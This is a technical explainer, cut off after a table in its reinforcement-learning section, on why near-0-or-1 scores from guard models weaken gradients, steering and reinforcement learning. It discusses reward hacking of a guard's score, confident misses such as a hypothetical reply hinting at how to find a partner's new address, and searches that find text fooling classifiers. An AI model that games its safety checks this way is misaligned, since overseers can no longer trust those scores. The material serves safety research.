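# Why saturated safety classifiers make poor optimization signals

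## What is a saturated safety classifier, and how is its score reused?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text, or a prompt together with its response, for harm. Companies that run chatbots use it mostly to filter what users type and what the chatbot answers, and a classifier used this way is also called a guard model. Because the score costs little and needs no human labeller, developers also try to maximize it, either while training a language model or while the model generates text. A classifier is saturated when its scores lie so near 0 or 1 that texts differing in harm get almost the same score. Saturation does limited damage to a filter but much more when developers use the score for optimization.

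In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot how to find the new address of a former partner who moved to get away from him. One response declines, explains why, and points him to a counselling service. Another says only, "I can't help with that." A third opens with a paragraph on respecting her privacy, then explains which kinds of public record tend to list a new address. The guard model scores all three as 0.999 safe. As a filter, it has made one mistake, which is passing the third response. But a training procedure that uses only the score treats all three as equally good.

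The third response is a confident miss, a harmful response that the classifier passes as safe with high confidence. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested a commercial safety judge called Jev on human-labeled responses, and Jev passed about one in nine of the harmful ones with a confidence of at least 0.93.

### From text to threshold

Most current guards are themselves language models. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to begin its answer with the token "safe" or "unsafe", so that the probability of that first token can serve as the score. Before a language model emits a token, it assigns each candidate a logit, an unbounded raw score. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, write out the conversion from the two logits to a probability:

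p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_unsafe) turns this into the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = z_unsafe − z_safe. Some guards compute z directly with a small output layer instead of using a verdict token, then apply the same sigmoid. Finally, the guard flags the text if p(unsafe) is at least a threshold t.

The sigmoid preserves the order of the logits but distorts the distances between them. If the logit falls from 0 to −2, the probability of "safe" rises from 0.50 to 0.88. An equal drop from −7 to −9 raises it only from 0.9991 to 0.9999.

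This distortion hardly matters for a filter, which only needs to know which side of the threshold a score falls on. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found 99.8% of its scores pinned at 0 or 1. The guard still worked reasonably well as a filter. Its F1 score for detecting harmful responses, which combines precision and recall, was 76.6, compared with 77.3 for Na's own guard, which reads a smoother probability from a single pass. But when Na moved the threshold to allow at most one false alarm per hundred harmless texts, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because there were almost no intermediate scores at which to set the threshold.

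An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for higher scores, needs those intermediate values to tell which of two passing responses is better, and preferably by how much. But many guards behave more like a switch. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed prompts to several guards a tenth at a time and tracked the probability each guard gave to "unsafe". They expected it to climb as evidence accumulated, but it often jumped from low to nearly 1 when one suspicious fragment appeared, such as "credit card details".

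### Three ways to reuse the score

The most direct way to reuse the score is to differentiate it with respect to the vectors that represent the text. The resulting gradient gives the direction in which to change those vectors to make the score safer. Because words are discrete, developers apply the change to the language model's internal activations or to a continuous stand-in for the text. This works only if the gradient is not too small, and it shrinks toward zero as the sigmoid flattens at both ends.

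Classifiers were used to score toxicity and steer text generators before today's guard models existed. Google released Perspective API, a toxicity scorer for online comments, in 2017. In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues published Plug and Play Language Models, which steered the text generator GPT-2 with gradients from small attribute classifiers, including one for toxicity. Llama Guard followed in December 2023, with separate instructions for judging the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards with a filter for finished text and a monitor that checks each token as it appears. It also describes a training run that uses the filter's verdict as a reward.

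Using the verdict as a reward requires only scores for whole samples, not access to the classifier's internals. The language model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt. A policy-gradient method samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, takes the average over a group of responses to the same prompt. *RePolicy* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a safeguard for AI agents, describes it as comparing rewards within each group. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, each training step covered 32 prompts with eight responses apiece. If all eight responses to a prompt get the same score, none is above average.

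Developers usually add a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reward. The divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.001 in their main runs, which constrains the policy only lightly. The penalty is partly a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without achieving, or while undermining, what the reward was meant to measure. A policy that learned to write like the third response in the example above would be hacking the guard's score.

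The reward can be continuous or binary. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the guard's probability of "safe", normalised over the two verdict tokens, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a binary reward that is 1 if the guard labels both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues ran both forms with the same judge. Their continuous reward was 1 − p(harm), and their binary reward was 1 whenever p(harm) was below 0.5. Because the judge was the same, their study is useful for separating the effect of the threshold from the quality of the judge.

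The remaining reuse steers generation at run time without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses, discards those that a safety classifier rejects, and returns the one that a separate reward model rates highest among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses a toy problem to show how this search can favor unsafe responses. Of the candidate responses, 39% are safe and pass the classifier, 60% fail it, and 1% are unsafe but pass. The reward model sometimes overrates the unsafe 1% by a wide margin. With one draw, about 2% of the responses that pass are unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% of the returned responses are unsafe, because a pool that large nearly always contains an unsafe response that the reward model overrates more than any safe one. Choosing at random among the responses that pass keeps the figure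 near its one-draw level. The numbers are artificial, and the effect disappears without the reward model's particular errors. But the classifier's error rate per response is the same at every N, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic can be a poor guide to how often a search will return unsafe responses.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifiers of this kind work as filters but "cannot serve as inner-loop rewards", because their probabilities are either too sharply peaked or, in judges that deliberate at length, too flat. This seems too strong as a general rule. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Jev's probability plus a term for helpfulness, and the success rate of attacks on a standard benchmark fell from 0.287 to at most 0.033. Whether a score can serve as a reward appears to depend on the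 classifier, what the score is combined with, and how strongly the policy is optimized against it.

### How a guard differs from a preference reward model

The usual reward in language-model training comes from a different kind of model. A preference reward model learns from pairs: annotators see two responses to one prompt and mark the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response y a real-valued score r(x, y) for the prompt x, and sets the probability that annotators prefer response a to response b at

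P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Training minimises −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over the pairs in which response a was preferred to response b. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt does not change the loss, and no particular value of r means "safe".

A guard applies a sigmoid to the score that the optimizer receives, whereas a preference model applies it inside the training loss and outputs r itself, which has no ceiling at 1. The labels also differ. In the opening example, a guard's labels would mark two responses "safe" and one "unsafe", without ranking the helpful refusal above the curt one. Pairwise preference labels could rank them if annotators had compared refusals with each other.

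Squashing explains only part of a guard's weakness as a reward. Jiang and colleagues measured how often guards could pick the safer of two responses, using pairs where annotators had chosen on grounds of safety. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.84 when it labelled single responses from a related dataset, but it chose correctly in only 59% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Their own reward model reached 76%, though it had trained on pairs from the same source. The sigmoid preserves order, so any wrong ordering in the probabilities was already in the logits. Using the raw logit instead of the probability would restore the distances between scores but leave those ordering errors in place.

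### Four things called saturation

So far, saturation has referred to the classifier's output, where probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. Texts near the same extreme still get different scores, but the differences are very small.

Applying a hard threshold removes differences in score between responses on the same side of it. With a threshold of 0.5, a response with a 0.51 chance of being safe and one with a 0.99 chance both get a reward of 1. This happens even when the underlying score is finely graded, so a developer can create the problem by thresholding a classifier that did not have it.

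The responses a policy samples for a prompt can also all pass or all fail. This depends on the policy and the prompt as much as on the classifier, and it becomes more common as training succeeds. Before training, the Qwen team drew eight responses to each prompt from the model they meant to train and discarded the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because identical labels provide no training signal. With a graded score, the equivalent is low reward variance, meaning little spread in the rewards among the responses the policy is likely to give to one prompt.

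Researchers also call a benchmark saturated when all the models tested on it score near the maximum. That is a separate measurement problem, but one example is relevant here. In an exploratory write-up, Maruyama and Pace tested how well a simple direction in a language model's activations separates harmful from harmless prompts. The separation was close to perfect even at the earliest checkpoints, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewording the test prompts reduced it sharply. A few telltale words had been enough to distinguish the two sets, and a guard can learn from such words too.

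### Why classifiers become so sure

Guards usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. For a text with label y (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and predicted probability p, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. The loss approaches zero as p approaches the correct label, but never reaches zero.

Training data are separable when some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. In a linear classifier, doubling those weights doubles every logit, which lowers the loss without changing any decision. For an unsafe text, moving the logit from 4 to 8 cuts the loss from about 0.018 to 0.0003, and each further doubling lowers it again. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the theorem that, on separable data, the size of the weights grows without limit while their direction converges to the separator that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. *The Implicit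 Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) contains the original proof and also shows that the direction converges very slowly. Training past the last training error can therefore help, even while the loss on held-out data rises.

The theorem covers linear classifiers and some restricted cases of deep networks. A guard is a large pretrained model that is fine-tuned only briefly (about one pass over the data for Llama Guard), and real labels contain errors, so its logits should not be expected to grow without bound. But training still pushes in that direction, because a larger logit lowers the loss even after an example is classified correctly.

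The training data add to that pressure. Ding and colleagues point out that most public moderation datasets carry only a safe/unsafe label and perhaps a category of harm. A mild violation and a severe one therefore get the same target. Borderline cases are also scarce. The Qwen team wanted a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context, but found few such examples in a collection of more than a million. To get more, they trained one model to be strict and another to be lenient, and applied the label wherever the two disagreed.

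Training on clear-cut examples is common in the field but not necessary. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's team chose mainly examples to which an existing model gave a probability near 0.5, and kept a tenth of the confident cases as a check against confident errors. Lek and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the training target than to the data. A guard trained to predict a single verdict token can succeed by using any feature that separates the two classes, and the loss doesn't require it to account for the rest of the text.

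Published measurements show that very high confidence is common. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, studied nine guards and found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence between 90% and 100%. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are positive. Liu and colleagues found that these guards were overconfident, meaning they were wrong more often than their confidence implied. A guard can be saturated without making such errors, however. If it gives 0.999 to both the helpful refusal and the curt one, it is right about both, but its score provides almost no signal for training a policy to prefer the helpful one.

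## Why does the gradient through a saturated classifier vanish?

If a safety classifier gives a score of 0.999 to a response and to every small variation on it, the gradient of the score is close to zero. The flatness usually comes from the sigmoid at the end of the classifier, not from the network that computes the logit. Optimizing the logit directly avoids much of this problem, but the logit is unbounded, so the optimizer has no natural stopping point.

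### The slope of the sigmoid

Let p be the probability of "safe" and s the logit that goes with it, z_safe − z_unsafe, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Differentiating with respect to s gives

dp/ds = e^(−s) / (1 + e^(−s))²

The derivative of p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) with respect to s is e^(−s)/(1 + e^(−s))². This is the product of p and e^(−s)/(1 + e^(−s)), which equals 1 − p, so the slope is p(1 − p). The slope peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

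| Logit s | p | Slope p(1 − p) | Fraction of the maximum slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 1/2.4 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 1/38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1/5,500 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 1/120,000,000 |

The slope, p(1 − p), is the same at a logit and its negative, because negating the logit swaps p and 1 − p. Past a logit of about 5, each further unit divides the slope by roughly 2.7.

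To change a text, or a language model's activations, an optimizer needs the gradient with respect to the vector h that represents them. By the chain rule,

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇s

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to h. The factor ∇s depends on the network and can be large even when p(1 − p) is tiny. Suppose a developer picks a step size that works well for texts with logits near 0. If ∇s has about the same length everywhere, a text with a logit of −10, which the guard rates as almost certainly unsafe, moves only 1/5,500 as far. The texts that most need changing change least.

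### When rounding makes the slope exactly zero

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round a probability p that is close enough to 1 to exactly 1. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Just below 1, its values are 1/256 apart, so the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. A probability rounds to 1 once 1 − p drops below half that spacing, or 1/512, at a logit of about 6.2. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 binary digits, which raises the limit to a logit of about 17.

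Software libraries commonly compute the sigmoid's slope from the stored value of p. If that value is 1, the slope is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. A developer can make a slope of 0.000045 large enough to use by multiplying it by 5,500, but a slope of 0 stays 0 whatever it is multiplied by.

Floating-point formats space their values much more finely near 0 than near 1. At logits of 20 and 25, the probability of "unsafe" is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A 32-bit number stores both accurately, but the corresponding probabilities of "safe" both round to 1. A developer who saves the probability of "unsafe", or better the logit, therefore keeps distinctions among very safe texts that the probability of "safe" loses. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic for the final step helps less if the logits arrive in bfloat16, which stores numbers between 8 and 16 to the nearest sixteenth.

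### Probability, log-probability or logit

An optimizer can maximize the probability p, its logarithm, or the logit s. All three rank texts in the same order, but their gradients differ in size. With respect to s, the slope of p is p(1 − p). Dividing this by p gives the slope of log p, which is 1 − p. The slope of s is always 1.

| Objective | Slope | At s = −10 | At s = 0 | At s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
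| p | p(1 − p) | 0.000045 | 0.25 | 0.000045 |
| log p | 1 − p | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.000045 |
| s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximizing p gives a useful gradient only when p is in the middle of its range. Maximizing log p gives a large gradient on text that the guard rates unsafe, and the gradient shrinks as the rating improves. That would be ideal with a perfect classifier, since the optimizer would stop when the text was safe. But harmful text that the guard confidently rates safe also has a high logit. At s = 10, the gradient is as negligible for a harmful response as for a harmless one, so the optimizer barely changes either.

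Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, proved the corresponding result for image classifiers with many classes. The gradient of log p for the target class keeps its full size when the classifier is confident in another class, but goes to zero when the classifier is already confident in the target. Keeping only the sign of each component removes the dependence on size, but Ozbulak and colleagues point out that this fails in practice because the components eventually fall below the computer's numerical precision and round to zero, and the sign of zero is zero.

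The logit has no flat region, so it can still separate two responses that both score 0.999. But this also means an optimizer can keep raising it indefinitely. Raising s from 10 to 40 changes p by less than 0.00005, and nothing in a guard's training ensures that a text with a logit of 40 is safer than one with a logit of 10. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) altered 50 images to make a classifier assign them to a chosen class, and tracked the margin between that class's logit and the logits of the other classes. With log p as the objective, the margin rose quickly and then levelled off, because p is already close to 1 once the margin passes about 6. With the logit as the objective, the margin kept growing for as long as the optimization ran.

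When the classifier confidently rates a harmful response as safe, the logit still provides a gradient, but following it may not make the response less harmful, because the logit ranks responses in the same order as the classifier's probability, even where that order is wrong. In the hypothetical case of the man looking for his former partner, raising the harmful response's logit might remove the advice on public records, or it might only lengthen the opening paragraph on respecting her privacy.

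### The same problem in generative adversarial networks

Researchers who train image generators ran into this problem years before anyone optimized against a guard model. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. In the original formulation, the generator learns by minimizing log(1 − D) on its own images.

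With respect to the discriminator's logit, the slope of log(1 − D) is −D. Early in training the generator's images are poor, the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and D is close to 0. The slope is then close to 0 too, so the generator learns almost nothing at the stage when it has most to learn. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) already noted the problem and proposed maximizing log D instead. The slope of log D is 1 − D, which is close to 1 for a rejected image. This became known as the non-saturating loss, and it is the same function as log p in the table above. (Subtracting log(1 − D) from log D gives the logit, which is why the logit is flat at neither end.)

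Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared the two losses by holding a generator fixed while they trained a discriminator against it. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient didn't vanish, but it became unstable. According to the textbook *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), the non-saturating loss is still the common choice in practice, but it improves the generator's gradients without changing the underlying comparison between real and generated images, so a generator can still succeed by producing only a few kinds of image that confuse the discriminator. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, replaced the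 loss with a regularized one that scores generated images relative to real ones. They proved that training with it converges if it starts near a solution.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the generator as a kind of reinforcement learner that has access to the gradient of its reward as well as the reward itself. An optimizer that differentiates through a guard has the same access, but the parallel is limited. The tutorial notes that the discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes. If the generator finds a flaw in the discriminator, further training can remove it. Developers normally keep a guard fixed while they optimize against it, so its flaws remain. The flat region that matters is also at the opposite end of the classifier's output range. The non-saturating loss restores the gradient for images that the discriminator confidently rejects, but a guard's confident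 misses are texts that it confidently accepts, where this loss is flat.

### Evidence from robustness testing

The clearest measurements of vanishing gradients come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier err. Researchers search for these changes, usually by following the gradient to increase −log p for the correct class. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still gets right after this search. If the gradient has vanished, the search fails and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

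Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For correctly classified images, almost every component of the gradient was exactly zero. When they divided all the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, the gradient no longer vanished and the search found many more errors. The division didn't change any of the classifier's decisions, since the largest logit stayed the largest.

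They also designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class, and let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ be the largest, second-largest and third-largest logits. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest logit among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom equally, and adding a constant to every logit cancels out. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, which was right on 81.3% of unaltered images, a search using −log p gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%. A search using the new loss gave 44.50%, and a version that aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn gave 41.16%. So the classifier had looked nearly immune to attack when about half of its correct answers were fragile. (Its developers had reported 43.17%, so they had not relied on the misleading search.)

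Saturation ruined the gradient in this extreme case, but many classifiers still give usable ones. Over 43 classifiers, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% with −log p and 48.53% with the ratio loss, and for some well-known models the two losses gave almost the same result.

The ratio loss can't be used unchanged on a guard with two verdicts, because its denominator needs a third logit. With only "safe" and "unsafe", the natural substitute is to divide the difference between the two logits by its own absolute value, but the result is always 1 or −1, so its gradient is zero. The warning about measurement still applies. If a gradient-based search fails to find text that fools a guard, the guard may be robust, or it may only be saturated.

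Text classifiers show the same effect. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) took a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative and multiplied its logits until its average confidence was 99.98%. This changed no decisions, so accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 88.96%. But accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. When they rescaled the logits to a sensible range before the attack, it fell back to 17.82%.

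The experiment changes only the classifier's confidence, so nothing else can explain the difference. TextFooler tries substitutions and compares their scores without using gradients, so saturation hampers methods that only compare scores as well as those that differentiate them. Pushing confidence down to just above 50% also made the classifier look somewhat more robust under most of the attacks, presumably because scores squeezed together near 50% are as hard to compare as those near the end of the range.

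### Steering with a linear probe

The simplest classifier for steering a language model's activations is a linear probe, which computes its logit as a weighted sum of the activations, s = w·h + b. The gradient of s is the weight vector w, whatever the text. The gradient of p is then

∇p = p(1 − p) w

Saturation shortens this vector but never turns it. At a logit of 10 the gradient is 5,500 times shorter than at 0, and it still points along w. Dividing the gradient by its length therefore repairs the damage completely, unless rounding has already made it zero. A developer can also skip the gradient, since w is known. To move the logit from s to a chosen target s*, it is enough to add

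(s* − s) w / ‖w‖²

to the activations, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This also provides the stopping point that the bare logit lacks, though someone still has to choose the target.

Most published steering methods avoid saturation in one of these ways. Plug and Play Language Models, an early method for steering GPT-2, followed the gradient of log p but divided it by a power of its length. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trains a probe with a sigmoid to predict whether a model will call an external tool, but steers with a separate vector, the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes. The steering strength is preset to 4, 8 or 12, so the probe's confidence doesn't affect it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the direction fixed but adapts the strength to the context, and reports better results than with a single strength. This fits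 the idea that, with a linear direction, the remaining problem is choosing how far to move along it.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a single direction to work, at least for some concepts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on an argument that if a language model has learned the correct log-odds of a concept, all directions that make the concept more probable are parallel. It is less clear how often real models meet this condition.

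### When the classifier is nonlinear

The equation ∇p = p(1 − p) ∇s also holds for a nonlinear classifier, so at any given point the sigmoid changes only the length of the gradient. But ∇s now varies from point to point. In a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged), ∇s is constant within each of many small regions and jumps at the borders between them. A short step stays within one region, where the gradient is accurate, but a step long enough to move a text out of the deeply saturated range may cross many borders. Lengthening a tiny gradient can therefore move the activations far in a direction that was right only at the starting point.

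Two other effects can change the gradient's direction. A hidden ReLU unit with a negative input has zero slope, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, even when the logit is used. And in a guard with three verdicts, such as Qwen3Guard with its "controversial" label, the gradient of log p for "safe" is a sum of the directions away from the other two verdicts, each weighted by that verdict's probability. The gradient's direction therefore shifts as those probabilities change.

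Recent research suggests that the best steering direction depends on the starting point. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimated the shape of the activation space for concepts such as power-seeking and found that the shortest path along it was often much longer than the straight line. In tests on two small language models, steering along a curve worked better than along a line. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) scores an activation by its similarity to examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then follows the gradient of that score. In the paper's illustration, the wanted examples form two separate clusters. A single fixed vector moves activations into the empty space between the clusters, while the gradient moves each one to the nearer cluster. If similarity is a simple linear product, the method reduces to the fixed vector.

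Abdullaev and colleagues' method also has flat regions, because in its main version similarity falls to almost zero far from the examples. They divide each gradient by its length so that every step covers a fixed distance. They prove that a short enough step raises the score, but a developer who lengthens steps to escape a flat region may lose that guarantee.

The closest published method to steering with a guard is probably the one in *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025). It trains a small nonlinear classifier to recognize tones of voice or styles of debate from a model's activations, and steers with the classifier's gradient. The objective uses the raw logits, so the final layer can't flatten it. In tests on three language models, the method matched or beat two methods that use fixed vectors.

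Because logits have no upper limit, Oozeer and colleagues needed another way to choose the steering strength. They searched for the largest value at which a separate language model still judged the output coherent. Taking several small gradient steps improved the steering smoothly, but taking several large ones could degrade the text. This is consistent with the gradient being reliable only near the point where it is computed, though large enough changes to a model's activations can degrade its output for other reasons too.

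### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Vanishing guidance has had the most direct study in image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. With classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, a classifier trained on noisy images steers each step toward a chosen class y. If x_t is the noisy image at step t, the model would normally draw the next image from a distribution with mean μ(x_t) and variance σ_t². Guidance shifts the mean to

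μ(x_t) + γ σ_t² ∇ log p(y | x_t)

where γ sets the strength. The objective is log p, so the guidance fades once the classifier is confident that the image belongs to class y.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation*, found that the gradient vanishes too early. A classifier can recognize a bird from its outline and colour while the image still lacks a proper beak or feathers. From then on, the diffusion model fills in the details with little guidance about the class. They generated 5,000 images and recorded when the length of the gradient first fell below 0.15. For almost every image, this happened well before generation ended, but the timing varied, so no fixed schedule could compensate for all of them.

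To counter the vanishing gradient, Li and colleagues multiply it by a factor that grows with the classifier's confidence. They measure confidence by entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has probability 1. The factor is the maximum possible entropy divided by the current entropy. With a thousand classes, a classifier that gives 0.99 to one class and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.125, against a maximum of 6.9, so the gradient grows about 55-fold. They also add a term to the classifier's training loss that rewards higher entropy, to discourage overconfidence on noisy images.

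The main measure was Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better. The table shows results on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, for two diffusion models. One got its class information only from the classifier, and the other had also learned the classes itself.

| Method | FID, class information from classifier only | FID, model also knows the class |
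|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 12.0 | 4.59 |
| Training term only | 10.79 | 4.62 |
| Rescaling only | 7.98 | 4.01 |
| Both | 6.78 | 4.09 |

Rescaling accounts for most of the improvement, which is large only where the model depends on the classifier. The training term also helps there but makes almost no difference elsewhere. In a smaller comparison on 5,000 images, simpler fixes helped much less than the entropy rule. The FID was 20.17 with ordinary guidance, 19.84 with a constant boost after a chosen step, 19.08 with a boost triggered by a short gradient, and 16.56 with the entropy rule. The amount of rescaling evidently matters as well as the timing.

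These results show that a faded gradient can still point in a useful direction, which is encouraging for steering with a saturated guard. But the entropy rule has a flaw when there are only two verdicts, because entropy is low whenever the classifier is confident, whichever verdict it gives. At a logit of 10, where the guard is confident that the text is safe, the rule multiplies the slope of log p by about 1,400, raising it from 0.000045 to 0.06, which is a reasonable repair. At a logit of −10, the slope is already close to 1 and the rule multiplies it by the same 1,400, so a text that starts out plainly unsafe would get an enormous push. Image generation mostly avoids this problem because it starts from noise, on which the classifier is not confident.

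FID also measures how realistic images look, which makes it a poor measure of whether guidance achieves its purpose. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that guidance works mainly by pushing samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, and that different classifiers can send them along entirely different paths. An accurate classifier can still guide samples poorly. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that one without adversarial robustness gave gradients too unstable to use.

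Guidance can fail without obvious saturation. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) used classifiers to guide a diffusion model toward text in a required format. The best classifier's average score rose from 0.4 to 0.6, but the share of outputs in the right format hardly rose, and it was 0% on tests that required JSON, a strict data format. A vanished gradient would not have raised the average score by half, even if that average hides a mixture of scores near 0 and near 1. More likely, the classifier's score was a poor proxy for the format.

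None of these experiments on text isolates the effect of saturation on steering. Oozeer and colleagues used only logits, not probabilities, Abdullaev and colleagues gave every step the same length, and the study of formatted text did not vary its classifiers' confidence. A direct test would multiply a guard's logits by a constant, as Raina and colleagues did, without changing its decisions, and compare how well its gradient steers the same model before and after the scaling.

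## Why does reinforcement learning stall when most responses get the same score?

Reinforcement learning stalls when the classifier gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy samples, because no response then counts as better than the others. The sigmoid's vanishing slope does not stop training directly, since reinforcement learning uses only the scores and never differentiates the classifier.

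### Only differences in reward count

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to a prompt, and r(y) the reward for that response. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible responses. Only π depends on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is the sum of r(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient equals the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over responses drawn from the policy. A developer can estimate this average by sampling.

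The probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) on its own is zero. Subtracting the mean reward r̄ therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

gradient = average of (r(y) − r̄) ∇log π(y)

If all responses get the same reward, every term in the gradient is zero, whether that reward is 0 or 1. If the rewards are almost the same, the gradient is small, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π(y).

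Saturation shrinks this bound. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 increases the probability by 0.38, but raising it from 7 to 9 increases it by only 0.0008. If half of a policy's responses have the lower logit and half have the higher one, the bound is about 480 times smaller for logits of 7 and 9 than for logits of 0 and 2.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

For a given prompt, reward variance is the average squared distance between the reward of each of the policy's responses and their mean reward. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn responses. A reward model's accuracy, by contrast, is the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order, however small the gap between their scores.

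Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is. If V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, then raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes at least a constant times V^(−1/3). The same limit applies to raising any other measure of quality, including the one the developer cares about. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the policy's parameters affect its logits.

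A thousandfold drop in V therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. In the sigmoid example above, V drops about 230,000-fold, and the minimum time rises about 60-fold. Actual training can take longer. Razin and colleagues proved this limit by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. Otherwise, a gradient that started small could grow quickly, and training could recover.

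An accurate reward model does not guarantee fast training. They proved that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training take arbitrarily long, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The accurate model ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same reward to every response the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one ranks most pairs incorrectly but scores one good response far above all the others. A saturated guard that ranks responses correctly would resemble the accurate model.

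To test the theory, the researchers trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with several reward models. They used an existing high-quality reward model's scores as the ground truth, in place of human judgment. They trained five new reward models on preference pairs, varying the share of pairs that came from the language model's own responses. They made a sixth by squeezing the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models, with their scores rescaled to a common range.

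| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

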